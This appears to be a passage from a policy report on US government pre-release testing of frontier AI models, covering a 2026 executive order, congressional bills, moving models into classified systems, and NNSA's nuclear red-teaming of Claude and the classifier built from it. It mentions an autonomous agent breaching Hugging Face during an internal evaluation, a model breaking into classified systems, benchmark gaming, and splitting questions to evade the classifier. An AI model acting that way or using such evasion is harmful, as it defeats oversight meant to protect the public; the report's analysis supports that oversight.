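An earlier draft of the order proposed a longer period of 90 days of mandatory testing, which the White House dropped in May after weeks of internal conflict, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. It is uncertain whether the testing would have been mandatory, because Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described it as voluntary before the signing. Nextgov/FCW also cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

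The order explicitly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A critic pointed out in Just Security that it could hardly have done so, because a president needs a statute to require permission to release a product, the order relies on none, and courts would quickly stop an attempt without one.

Christopher Koopman, who leads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that only part of the scheme is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that a company can decline to hand over a model but can't decline the label, which the NSA assigns using a classified test that the company can neither see nor contest. He is right about the text, but the NSA can't test an unreleased model it doesn't have. A developer that refuses to cooperate will mostly face the label after release, when the NSA can use the model like anyone else.

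The advantage of secret benchmarks is that a developer can't train a model to do well or badly on questions it has never seen. But the order says only that agencies will share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model crossed the threshold without learning why, which would make the model harder to fix.

The framework does not cover open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told major developers about this exclusion in August, on the same day that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI. The exclusion is strange because testing before release matters most for open-weight models. A company can withdraw or patch a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have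 downloaded. The most likely explanation is that the administration did not want to burden a part of the industry it is trying to promote. The exclusion also fits poorly with the aims of the NSA, whose deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", as DiMolfetta reported the same month.

### Pressure from outside the order

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says this ended public access to them. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both accounts could be true, because a company that can't reliably identify its foreign users may have to block everyone.

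On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities before the launch, and was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

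The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. The Center has political reasons to be hostile, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is not its natural ally, reached much the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the OpenAI preview. The best evidence is OpenAI's own statement that it changed its launch after the government made a request.

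It is uncertain how much of this came from the order. Export controls rest on separate legislation, so Commerce would have had that power with or without a testing framework, and two cases in one month don't establish a rule. Still, a developer deciding in July 2026 whether to decline early access had to consider what had just happened to Anthropic. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that a company that does so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner.

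How the government chooses those partners is an open question too. In the Federation of American Scientists piece on the order, Liu noted that there are no public criteria and proposed that NIST publish some, based on what a partner does. It matters abroad as well. The 2024 agreements assumed close work with Britain's institute, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access. The White House showed the finished framework only to participating companies, and it was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, raised the same issue. (He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent voices.)

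### Bills in Congress

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed rules for frontier developers, but few of the bills would give government testers access to a model before release. The table includes two bills that mainly concern audits and shutdowns because news reports often group them with testing bills.

| Proposal | What developers must do | Who tests | Power to stop a model | Status in late November 2026 |
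|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Join a testing programme and provide weights, code and data on request | Energy Department | Fines for deploying without taking part | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Lieu, Moran) | Keep the ability to shut a system down and report incidents within 15 days | No government tester | Homeland Security may order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
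| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Assess safety, undergo independent audits, report incidents | Developers and outside auditors | Commerce may issue an emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Give the NSA the model and documents before release | NSA | Release generally waits until the developer follows NSA recommendations | In two House committees |
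| Anthropic's draft bill | Test for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents | Developers and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Shared privately with members of Congress |

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, comes closest to compulsory government testing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would look at cyber threats and at help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from a slow agency, but a model could be released before its review was finished because the NSA was short of staff. The NSA has no obvious expertise in biology, so it would need the Energy Department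 or Homeland Security to do much of the work.

Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar for blocking a model. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits nuclear weapons, which is surprising given that Anthropic was the first company to take its model to NNSA. Anthropic also has an interest in making rules for itself hard to use, which is a reason to discount the draft a little. But requiring Commerce to go before a judge does answer the worry about secret executive pressure.

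Other lawmakers want to strengthen CAISI. In June the House Science Committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put the center into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework also includes a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

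The prospects for all of these changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Representative Lori Trahan may now advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. President Trump can still veto any bill that passes. Crowell & Moring expects frontier safety to be a priority in the new Congress but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

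### Voluntary or compulsory

Voluntary access has been quick to arrange. AISI signed its first two agreements without any new law, and CAISI could rewrite them when the administration's priorities changed. Cooperation also helps with the testing itself, because testers need the developer's engineers to explain how to get the best performance from a model. A company that hands over a model under threat of a fine may provide only what the law requires, without that help.

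Compulsory testing can also do harm if the government isn't ready. If models can't be released until they are tested, and only a handful of cleared people can run the tests, harmless models will be delayed along with dangerous ones. The Congressional Research Service also raised the risk that attackers will target sensitive details about the models collected on government computers. This risk applies to both systems but grows with the number of models handed over.

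The main argument for requiring developers to provide access is that voluntary access is least reliable where the government needs it most. A developer that suspects its new model is dangerous has the most reason to avoid an outside test, and one that is behind its rivals has a reason to skip a test that they accept. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that private testing organisations can't fill these gaps because they lack the security clearances and the capacity. He is clearly right about the clearances for nuclear testing.

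A second argument for a statute is that it would limit the government as well as the companies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Companies could know in advance what they must hand over and what could block a release, and they could contest a decision. The June 2026 arrangement gave them none of these protections.

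Much of the disagreement is about the power to block releases, which Congress could separate from access. A law could require developers to give cleared testers a specified version of each frontier model a fixed number of days before release, and leave the release decision with the company. That would close the gap in coverage without creating a licence. A company could still release a model after an alarming test result, but agencies would at least know about the danger. This seems the better first step for classified testing, which most obviously lacks a guaranteed supply of models. It would work only if Congress also paid for enough cleared testers to use the days before release.

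### How failure shows

A company rarely announces that it has stopped cooperating, so a programme has to watch for smaller signs.

The first is **late delivery**. For each model, the agency should record when testers got a working copy and when the company released it, then compare that interval with the one for the company's previous model. A developer that gave testers four weeks last year and four days this year has changed its behaviour, even if it has kept to the agreement. An evaluation that ends after release is another sign, unless the release date moved.

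Timing access by counting back from release can be misleading, because a model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Access 30 days before release would have come too late for that model. The FRONTIER Act is unusual in letting Commerce restrict a company's internal use of a model as well as its release.

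**Weaker versions** are harder to spot. A company might supply an early copy from partway through training, leave some filters on, withhold the tools that customers get, or limit how many questions testers can ask. The reason may be innocent, such as the model being unfinished. Testers can check by running the same unclassified questions on the public model once it is out. If the public version, with all its safeguards, does clearly better on ordinary tasks, they tested a weaker version and should treat their earlier findings as a minimum. In a classified environment, the same check also shows whether the model lost performance when it was moved there.

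A developer that declines to give the government early access usually does so without openly refusing. It has no announced agreement, calls a new model a minor update, or releases the weights openly and so falls outside the framework. Outsiders can find some of these cases by checking which of the past year's frontier models CAISI or the NSA had before release, but they can't find all of them because neither agency publishes a list. Congress could require both agencies to give its intelligence committees that list in classified form. Without it, lawmakers deciding whether to make access compulsory have to take the agencies' and companies' word that voluntary access is working.

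## Moving a model into a classified environment

After a developer agrees to share a model, engineers must move it onto a computer with no connection to the public internet, and an official must approve its use there. NSM-25's 30-day limit on NNSA's evaluations did not include the time for this work. The three current routes are a commercial cloud already approved for Top Secret, a laboratory's own supercomputer, and a cloud that NNSA approved for Secret Restricted Data in June 2026.

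### Getting the weights across

Engineers choose one version of the model and copy its weights, along with all the software it needs to run, because a computer on a closed network can't download a missing part. They compute a checksum for each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Then they encrypt the files and carry them in on a drive, or send them through a device that passes data in only one direction. Staff inside scan the files for malicious code, compare the checksums and load the model onto the chips. A drive that has been connected to a classified machine generally has to stay in the classified environment.

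Moving a model into a classified environment takes both the developer's engineers, who know how to make it run well, and the staff who operate the secure system, who have clearances but may never have handled a frontier model. The engineers can't enter without clearances, and an agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each application.

Once the model is in use, the agency should log every question and answer, along with the user, the time and the exact model version. Without a log, testers can't repeat a result and investigators can't trace a leak. The log is sensitive, so it needs strong protection.

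A newer model starts the process again, though later rounds should go faster because the hardware and most of the software already have approval.

### Authorization to operate and impact levels

An authorization to operate is a signed decision by a senior official to accept the risk of running a particular system. The official first receives a description of the system, an assessor's findings on whether its protections work, and a list of weaknesses that still need fixing. The official can refuse, set conditions or limit the approval to a fixed period. An agency that uses an already approved cloud can rely on the earlier assessment of the provider's buildings, guards and networks, and needs to assess only what it adds.

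The Defense Department sorts cloud services into impact levels by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Levels 2, 4 and 5 are for unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, assesses a service for a given level, and the military organization that wants the service then signs its own authorization.

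Level 7 is harder to define. Breaking Defense calls it a semi-official term, and Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* says the level above 6 is "not specified". According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), it supports "highly restricted data", which should not be confused with the legal term Restricted Data. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy AI for operational use at Levels 6 and 7, but this does not show that their models were already running there, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising the details.

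### Amazon's Top Secret cloud

A 2013 partnership between Amazon and the intelligence agencies opened the way for Amazon's cloud to handle classified material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Over the following years Amazon built secure computing for Secret and Top Secret data, and in 2023 and 2024 it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A person familiar with the relationship said the relationship had helped Anthropic get into the military's systems. Amazon declined to comment.

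Axios does not say when NNSA's Top Secret copy of Claude 3 Sonnet was ready. If testers used it from the start of testing, a month after the model's release, the installation took a few weeks at most. It could go that quickly only because Amazon had already spent years building the cloud and getting it approved.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) later opened this route to other agencies. In *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, apparently from around the start of 2025, AWS announced that Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers, had authority to operate in the Top Secret cloud. It launched there without two features that AWS already sold to ordinary customers, one that searches a customer's documents and one that lets a model carry out tasks in several steps.

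AWS also states that Bedrock does not retain customers' questions or share them with the model's developer. That protects a physicist's questions, but an agency that wants a record of them has to keep its own log.

OpenAI chose a different arrangement for its own classified work with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own safety software and classifiers and keeps cleared staff involved. A developer can enforce limits on use only if it, or its software, sees what people ask. This arrangement is reasonable for everyday users, but OpenAI also said it was not giving the department models with the safeguards removed. An agency already running a model at the Secret level may therefore still need a separate copy with reduced safeguards for red-teaming.

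### Venado at Los Alamos

In April 2024, Los Alamos opened Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 NVIDIA chips of the kind that run large AI models, for unclassified science. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement, announced in January 2025, under which OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado. Researchers from the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

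According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a newer model, o3. The weights were not a government secret, so the guards were presumably there to protect OpenAI's property.

The public accounts differ slightly on when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, describes the move as under way. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox dates the move to August. Together, these accounts suggest that it happened between May and 28 August 2025. If Vox has the order right, engineers loaded o3 while Venado was still open to unclassified work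 and later moved the whole computer, with the model on it, to the classified network.

The move cut off research projects that had been using Venado, because people without clearances can't use a computer on a classified network. This is one reason Los Alamos National Laboratory is getting two more machines, Mission and Vision. Vox expected both in summer 2026, but the lab gives 2027 as the date for Mission, which will do only classified work.

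### NNSA's cloud for Secret Restricted Data

On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, built with AWS, that can hold Restricted Data classified up to Secret. It was the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, which apparently means the approval covers NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites together. NNSA did not publish the cost or name any AI model that would run there.

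In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026), NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, gave the reason for using a cloud. He said that NNSA had been the leading customer for supercomputers for 30 years, but that industry now spends far more on AI than the government does, and an agency that takes five to seven years to buy a system could not keep up.

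NNSA had been testing Claude with questions about nuclear weapons for two years before this approval, but it has not explained where its testers handled Restricted Data during that time. They may have had a narrower approval or kept the sensitive comparisons on other computers.

NNSA was also short of equipment for testing. In December 2025 the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computers, began investing $28.4 million in three NNSA projects, one of which is infrastructure for building and testing AI models. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* states that limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". NNSA had a reason to stress what it lacked because it was asking for money, but NSM-25 had directed the Energy Department to seek this rapid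 testing ability by February 2025.

### Comparing the routes

| | Amazon's Top Secret cloud | Venado | NNSA's Secret Restricted Data cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a month from release to first tests for Claude 3 Sonnet, after years of preparation | About four months from agreement to delivery, and up to seven to classified use | Unknown, as NNSA has named no model |
| Cost | Agencies use models on demand and buy no computers | A supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and lasts three to five years; moving it displaced other research | Not published |
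| Developer's weights | Stay with a company that already hosts them commercially | Sit on a government laboratory's computer | Would probably sit with AWS, inside a system that NNSA authorizes |
| Secrecy of questions | AWS says it neither keeps them nor passes them to the developer | Stay on a network that three laboratories share | Stay within NNSA's sites, on infrastructure AWS supplies |

A cloud is the better choice for testing each new model as it comes out, because the provider can install one copy for all agencies. A laboratory's own computer is better for testers who need the weights themselves. A programme that does both will probably need both. AWS is behind two of the three, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so a rival developer could reasonably ask who at Amazon could access its weights.

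Developers also have reason to ask how well the government's networks would protect their weights. An official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this to the head of the NSA, which declined to comment. Neither account identifies the systems, and a model that the government is testing may start with access that a foreign spy would not have. Still, developers can't assume that their weights are safe just because a network is classified.

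The government might also keep or demand more than the developer agreed to. In February 2026, Pentagon officials suggested that they could use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to hand over its technology, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that experts disagreed about whether the law allowed it. Developers are somewhat better protected against this if they leave their weights with a cloud provider than if they deliver them to a government computer.

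### When an answer may itself be Restricted Data

A system is approved to hold information only up to a certain classification level, but nobody knows in advance what a model will answer. The usual precaution is to treat all output as classified at the system's level until a trained reviewer has marked it. This works only if that level is high enough. Some weapon design information is Top Secret, so a very good answer could be too sensitive for NNSA's new cloud. Testers who think such answers are possible should work on a Top Secret system, as NNSA did with Claude.

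Marking a model's output is fairly easy when the model has drawn on classified documents that a user supplied, because the reviewer can follow their markings. It is harder when the model has worked something out from public training data. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI output as "derived synthetic content", and the legal definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for such content. If the department's guides don't settle the matter, the reviewer refers it to the Director of Classification.

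The Energy Department decides whether information is Restricted Data, even when another agency ran the test, because the Atomic Energy Act gives it authority over such data across the whole government (Federal Register, 2018). If an NSA test produced a new and plausible detail about a warhead, the NSA could secure the transcript, but neither it nor the developer could decide whether the detail was Restricted Data.

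Classifying a test transcript mainly protects the expert's judgement that the model's answer is right. It does not restrict the model, which may already be on sale. The commercial version usually has the same or nearly the same weights, so a customer who got past its refusals might obtain the same answer. Zhang and Henderson note that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs. That would give the government evidence, but the developer would still need to know what to fix. In the Claude tests, NNSA addressed this by writing a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.

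The laboratories are also preparing to train models on their own classified data, which would make the weights classified too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia trained together. Each laboratory kept its data on site and sent only updated weights, which the software averaged into a single model. This makes the data less likely to be exposed, but some risk remains because a model can memorise passages from its training text. The laboratories put their rules for handling data and transferring weights into a joint memorandum.

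### Old models, spills and uncleared engineers

Even a quick installation can leave an agency with a model that is no longer the developer's newest. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and delivered it to Los Alamos in May. By 28 August, when the laboratory announced that o3 was running on the classified machine, OpenAI had released GPT-5.

A weapons scientist can do useful work with a model that is one generation old, but a tester looking for new dangers learns much less from it. For each model on a classified system, the programme should record how many newer models the developer has released. If models are regularly two or more releases behind by the time testing starts, the approval process is too slow. The best remedy is to approve the system together with a procedure for replacing models, so that new weights need only a short check rather than a new authorization.

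A spill happens when classified information reaches a system without approval to hold it. Los Alamos scientists use o3 from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT, and the laboratories also run OpenAI models for unclassified work, so a physicist could easily type a secret question into the wrong window. If that window belongs to a commercial service, the question may end up in the company's logs and backups, and the agency has to ask people without clearances to find and delete it. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* also warns that the pipelines and staging areas around AI systems often operate in less restricted spaces than the weapons networks. Agencies can lower the risk of spills by making the classified and unclassified chat windows look very different. A busy programme that never reports a spill is also a concern, because its staff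 may be missing spills or hiding them.

The shortage of cleared engineers is harder to see because the model still runs, though worse than it does at the company, and the laboratory's staff may not know that. Even if they notice, they can describe the fault to the developer only in unclassified terms, which may leave out the question that caused it. OpenAI planned for this at the national laboratories by offering cleared researchers to review uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Clearances often take months, and foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the field, generally can't get them. An agency should therefore ask a developer to name its candidates for clearance when the two sign an access agreement. If it waits until the model arrives, the developer may have replaced the model by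 the time the engineers are cleared.

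## The nuclear tests of Claude and the classifier built from them

After engineers installed Claude 3 Sonnet on Amazon's Top Secret cloud, NNSA staff could begin testing whether they could get it to help with a nuclear weapon. No other classified test of a frontier model has a fuller public record, though most of that record is about the classifier built from the tests.

### The red-teaming

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024 in the system card, or safety document, that it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Its August 2025 announcement of the filter gives the date as April 2024, the month the red-teaming began. The two sides probably reached an agreement in February and spent two months preparing. If so, they arranged the tests before Claude 3 Sonnet went on sale in March.

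NNSA also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. When Axios first reported the pilot in November 2024, it was unclear whether the work would continue under the next president, but it did. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude for a year before the two sides began to build safeguards, which means that year of testing ended around April 2025. It said the evaluations were continuing but did not name the later models.

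Anthropic's thresholds give some idea of what a bad result would have been. A model crosses the lower threshold, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the higher one, ASL-4, if it could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, for instance by designing a new weapon. Anthropic measures this help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

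For nuclear weapons, these thresholds call for quite different tests. An undergraduate needs the basics explained and also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply. A state that already has the material would gain most from the detailed design knowledge that the Energy Department presumes to be secret. A model could save that state a year of work even if it were useless to the undergraduate.

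Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own, so its judgement of this risk depends on NNSA's. NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic does not publish the results. The system card has about a dozen pages on biological tests, with scores and thresholds, but only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. That paragraph omits how many experts took part, whether they had a version with reduced safeguards, and whether Claude ever gave a correct answer that goes beyond the open literature.

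The filter may be a sign that the tests found something alarming, but NNSA might have helped build one as an easy precaution even if Claude had done badly on every question. Anthropic kept selling the models, so either NNSA found nothing that it thought should stop a sale, or the parties believed that safeguards could deal with what it found.

### A list that uncleared staff could read

After a year of questioning Claude, NNSA's experts used what they had learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.

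NNSA could share this list but not its findings, because the indicators describe what users ask for, while the findings depend on whether the model's answers were right. A physicist can tell a company that a pattern of questions deserves a second look without confirming any fact about how a warhead works. The list does reveal a little about what NNSA thinks matters, so a trained reviewer presumably had to check it as a whole.

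NNSA may have left the most telling signs off the list because they would point to something secret. A filter built from the list would then be weakest against a user who follows a path that only a weapons designer would recognise. Anthropic sensibly did not print the list in its announcement, since users could word their questions around it, but this means outsiders can't judge how good the list is.

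NNSA could have passed on its knowledge in several other ways.

| What NNSA gives the developer | What the developer can do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An overall score | Delay a release or strengthen safeguards in general | The developer doesn't know what to fix |
| A list of warning signs | Build a filter and keep improving it | The list omits signs that are themselves secret |
| A briefing for the developer's cleared staff | Fix particular weaknesses | Cleared staff can't explain the reasons to colleagues, and few will qualify for nuclear secrets |
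| A finished filter that NNSA trained on classified transcripts | Run the filter without seeing the transcripts | The filter itself may be classified, because it could have memorised parts of the transcripts |

The list of warning signs was probably the best of these for a company whose models change every few months. Anthropic can retrain its filter for each new model without waiting for NNSA, and needs NNSA again only when the signs change.

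### Why both sides used invented prompts

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which works rather like an email spam filter. To test it, they needed examples of harmful and harmless conversations, but neither side could supply real ones because NNSA had to keep its information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic describes this problem as harder than any technical part of the project.

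They used invented prompts instead, in a cycle:

1. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some harmful and some harmless.
3. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA.
4. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct label for each prompt.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and began again.

A spokesperson told FedScoop that there were more than 300 prompts and that Anthropic invented them to protect privacy (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*).

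The method let two organisations that could not share their data with each other agree on what the filter should do, but it is weaker as a test. Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's indicators and generated the test prompts from NNSA's examples, so a high score shows that the classifier learned what NNSA had described, but not that real bomb-makers would talk that way.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used the invented prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the published scores came from prompts that had already guided adjustments to the classifier, they overstate how well it works. Developers usually avoid this by setting aside some prompts and using them only once, for the final test. Anthropic's announcement does not mention whether it did this.

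Anthropic could have made a stronger test possible by giving NNSA a copy of the classifier to run on the classified transcripts of NNSA's own red-teaming. NNSA would then have needed to release only a percentage. Anthropic does not describe such a test, and any agency that copies the method should consider adding one.

### What the scores can and cannot establish

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

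These figures also reveal roughly how many prompts were harmful. With no harmless prompts flagged, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. Misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so harmful prompts must have been 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%, of the set. In a set of 300, that means about 219 harmful prompts, 81 harmless ones and 11 misses. (Allowing for rounding, a set of 312 to 319 prompts with 12 misses fits the percentages slightly better. The difference doesn't matter here.)

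Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to support much confidence about the rate of wrong flags. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on all 81, because 0.964 to the 81st power is about 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 3.6%. The 11 or 12 misses are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 3% to 9%. Both ranges account only for chance in the selection of prompts and assume that the invented prompts resemble real conversations.

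Axios first reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful, then corrected this to 5.2% of harmful conversations labelled as harmless. Missing harmful conversations is the worse error for NNSA, while flagging harmless ones is worse for a student, who might lose an answer she needs.

The 96.2% figure, which headlines rounded to 96%, is the least useful of the three because it depends on the share of test prompts that were harmful. The same classifier would have scored 97.4% if half the prompts had been harmful. On real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless, a filter that never flagged anything would be more than 99.99% accurate.

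### Why most flags may be wrong

Harmful nuclear conversations are rare, so most of the classifier's flags could be wrong even if it seldom flags a harmless conversation. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, a far lower rate than the test could establish. It would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful conversations but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

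| Conversations screened | Harmful ones | Wrong-flag rate | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million of all kinds | 100 | 3.6% | 360,000 | 95 | 0.03% |
| 10 million of all kinds | 100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 10 million of all kinds | 100 | 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 10,000 on nuclear subjects | 100 | 3.6% | 356 | 95 | 21% |

The conversation counts are made up, and the last row shows how much the results depend on them. Most people ask chatbots about recipes, homework and code, which a nuclear classifier should almost never flag by mistake. If only one conversation in a thousand touches on nuclear subjects and all the errors occur in those conversations, even the worst error rate consistent with the test would produce a workload that a small team could handle. The true figure for Claude is therefore probably well above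 the one in the table's first row, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how far.

Invented prompts can't establish how often the classifier wrongly flags real conversations. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags no more than one harmless conversation in 100,000, Anthropic would need about 300,000 harmless conversations with no wrong flags. It could collect that many from live use, and it could publish the share of flags that reviewers upheld, which would not expose secrets or users. Anthropic wrote only that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, which it found more complex and surprising than the test data.

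### Live use and the Middle East flags

By the August 2025 announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier as an experiment on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. If that share were 10%, a harmful conversation would have at most a 10% chance of being flagged, however good the classifier was. But a user who held 20 harmful conversations, each with a 10% chance of being screened, would have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once.

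Accounts differ on what happens after a flag. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block worrying conversations. Anthropic's own text describes monitoring, in which the model may already have answered by the time anyone reviews the conversation. The company can then only close the account or look for a pattern. Blocking can prevent the answer, but each wrong flag would stop an innocent user's conversation. With so few correct flags, a blocker would need to be far more accurate than the published test can show.

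In live use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing the news during "recent events in the Middle East", presumably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Anthropic then put these through a second review, called hierarchical summarization, which looks at several flagged conversations together. The added context allowed Anthropic to correctly identify them as harmless.

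In the example of 10,000 wrong flags, a second review that cleared 99% of them would leave 100, and about half the remaining flags would then be correct. But any real case cleared by mistake would be lost, and Anthropic gave no error rates for this step. Grouping helps reviewers recognise harmless patterns only among conversations the classifier has already flagged. If a careful user splits a project into questions that each look innocent, the classifier may flag none of them, and reviewers would then never see them.

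The classifier produces more wrong flags when nuclear weapons are in the news. A review team with just enough people for an ordinary week will fall behind at those times, when a real attempt would also be easiest to overlook.

Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations in live use came from an accidental test. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair blind test and more convincing than the invented prompts. But the testers worked for the company and were not trying to hide their interest from the classifier, whereas a foreign weapons programme would be.

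Agencies could make such blind tests routine. NNSA could write a few new prompts every month, send them through ordinary Claude accounts without warning, and count the flags. A falling count would show that the classifier had become less effective, perhaps because Anthropic had changed it or because users had found new ways of asking. Other warning signs are an indicator list unrevised since 2025, a long period with no flags, and a review team that clears everything it sees. Such a team may have no misuse to find, or it may have stopped looking closely.

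### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf doubts the filter's value because it would be moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. In that case, most of these calculations would be irrelevant. The AI Now Institute reports that she considers Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". By "magic trick" she presumably means that the company takes credit when no bomb appears.

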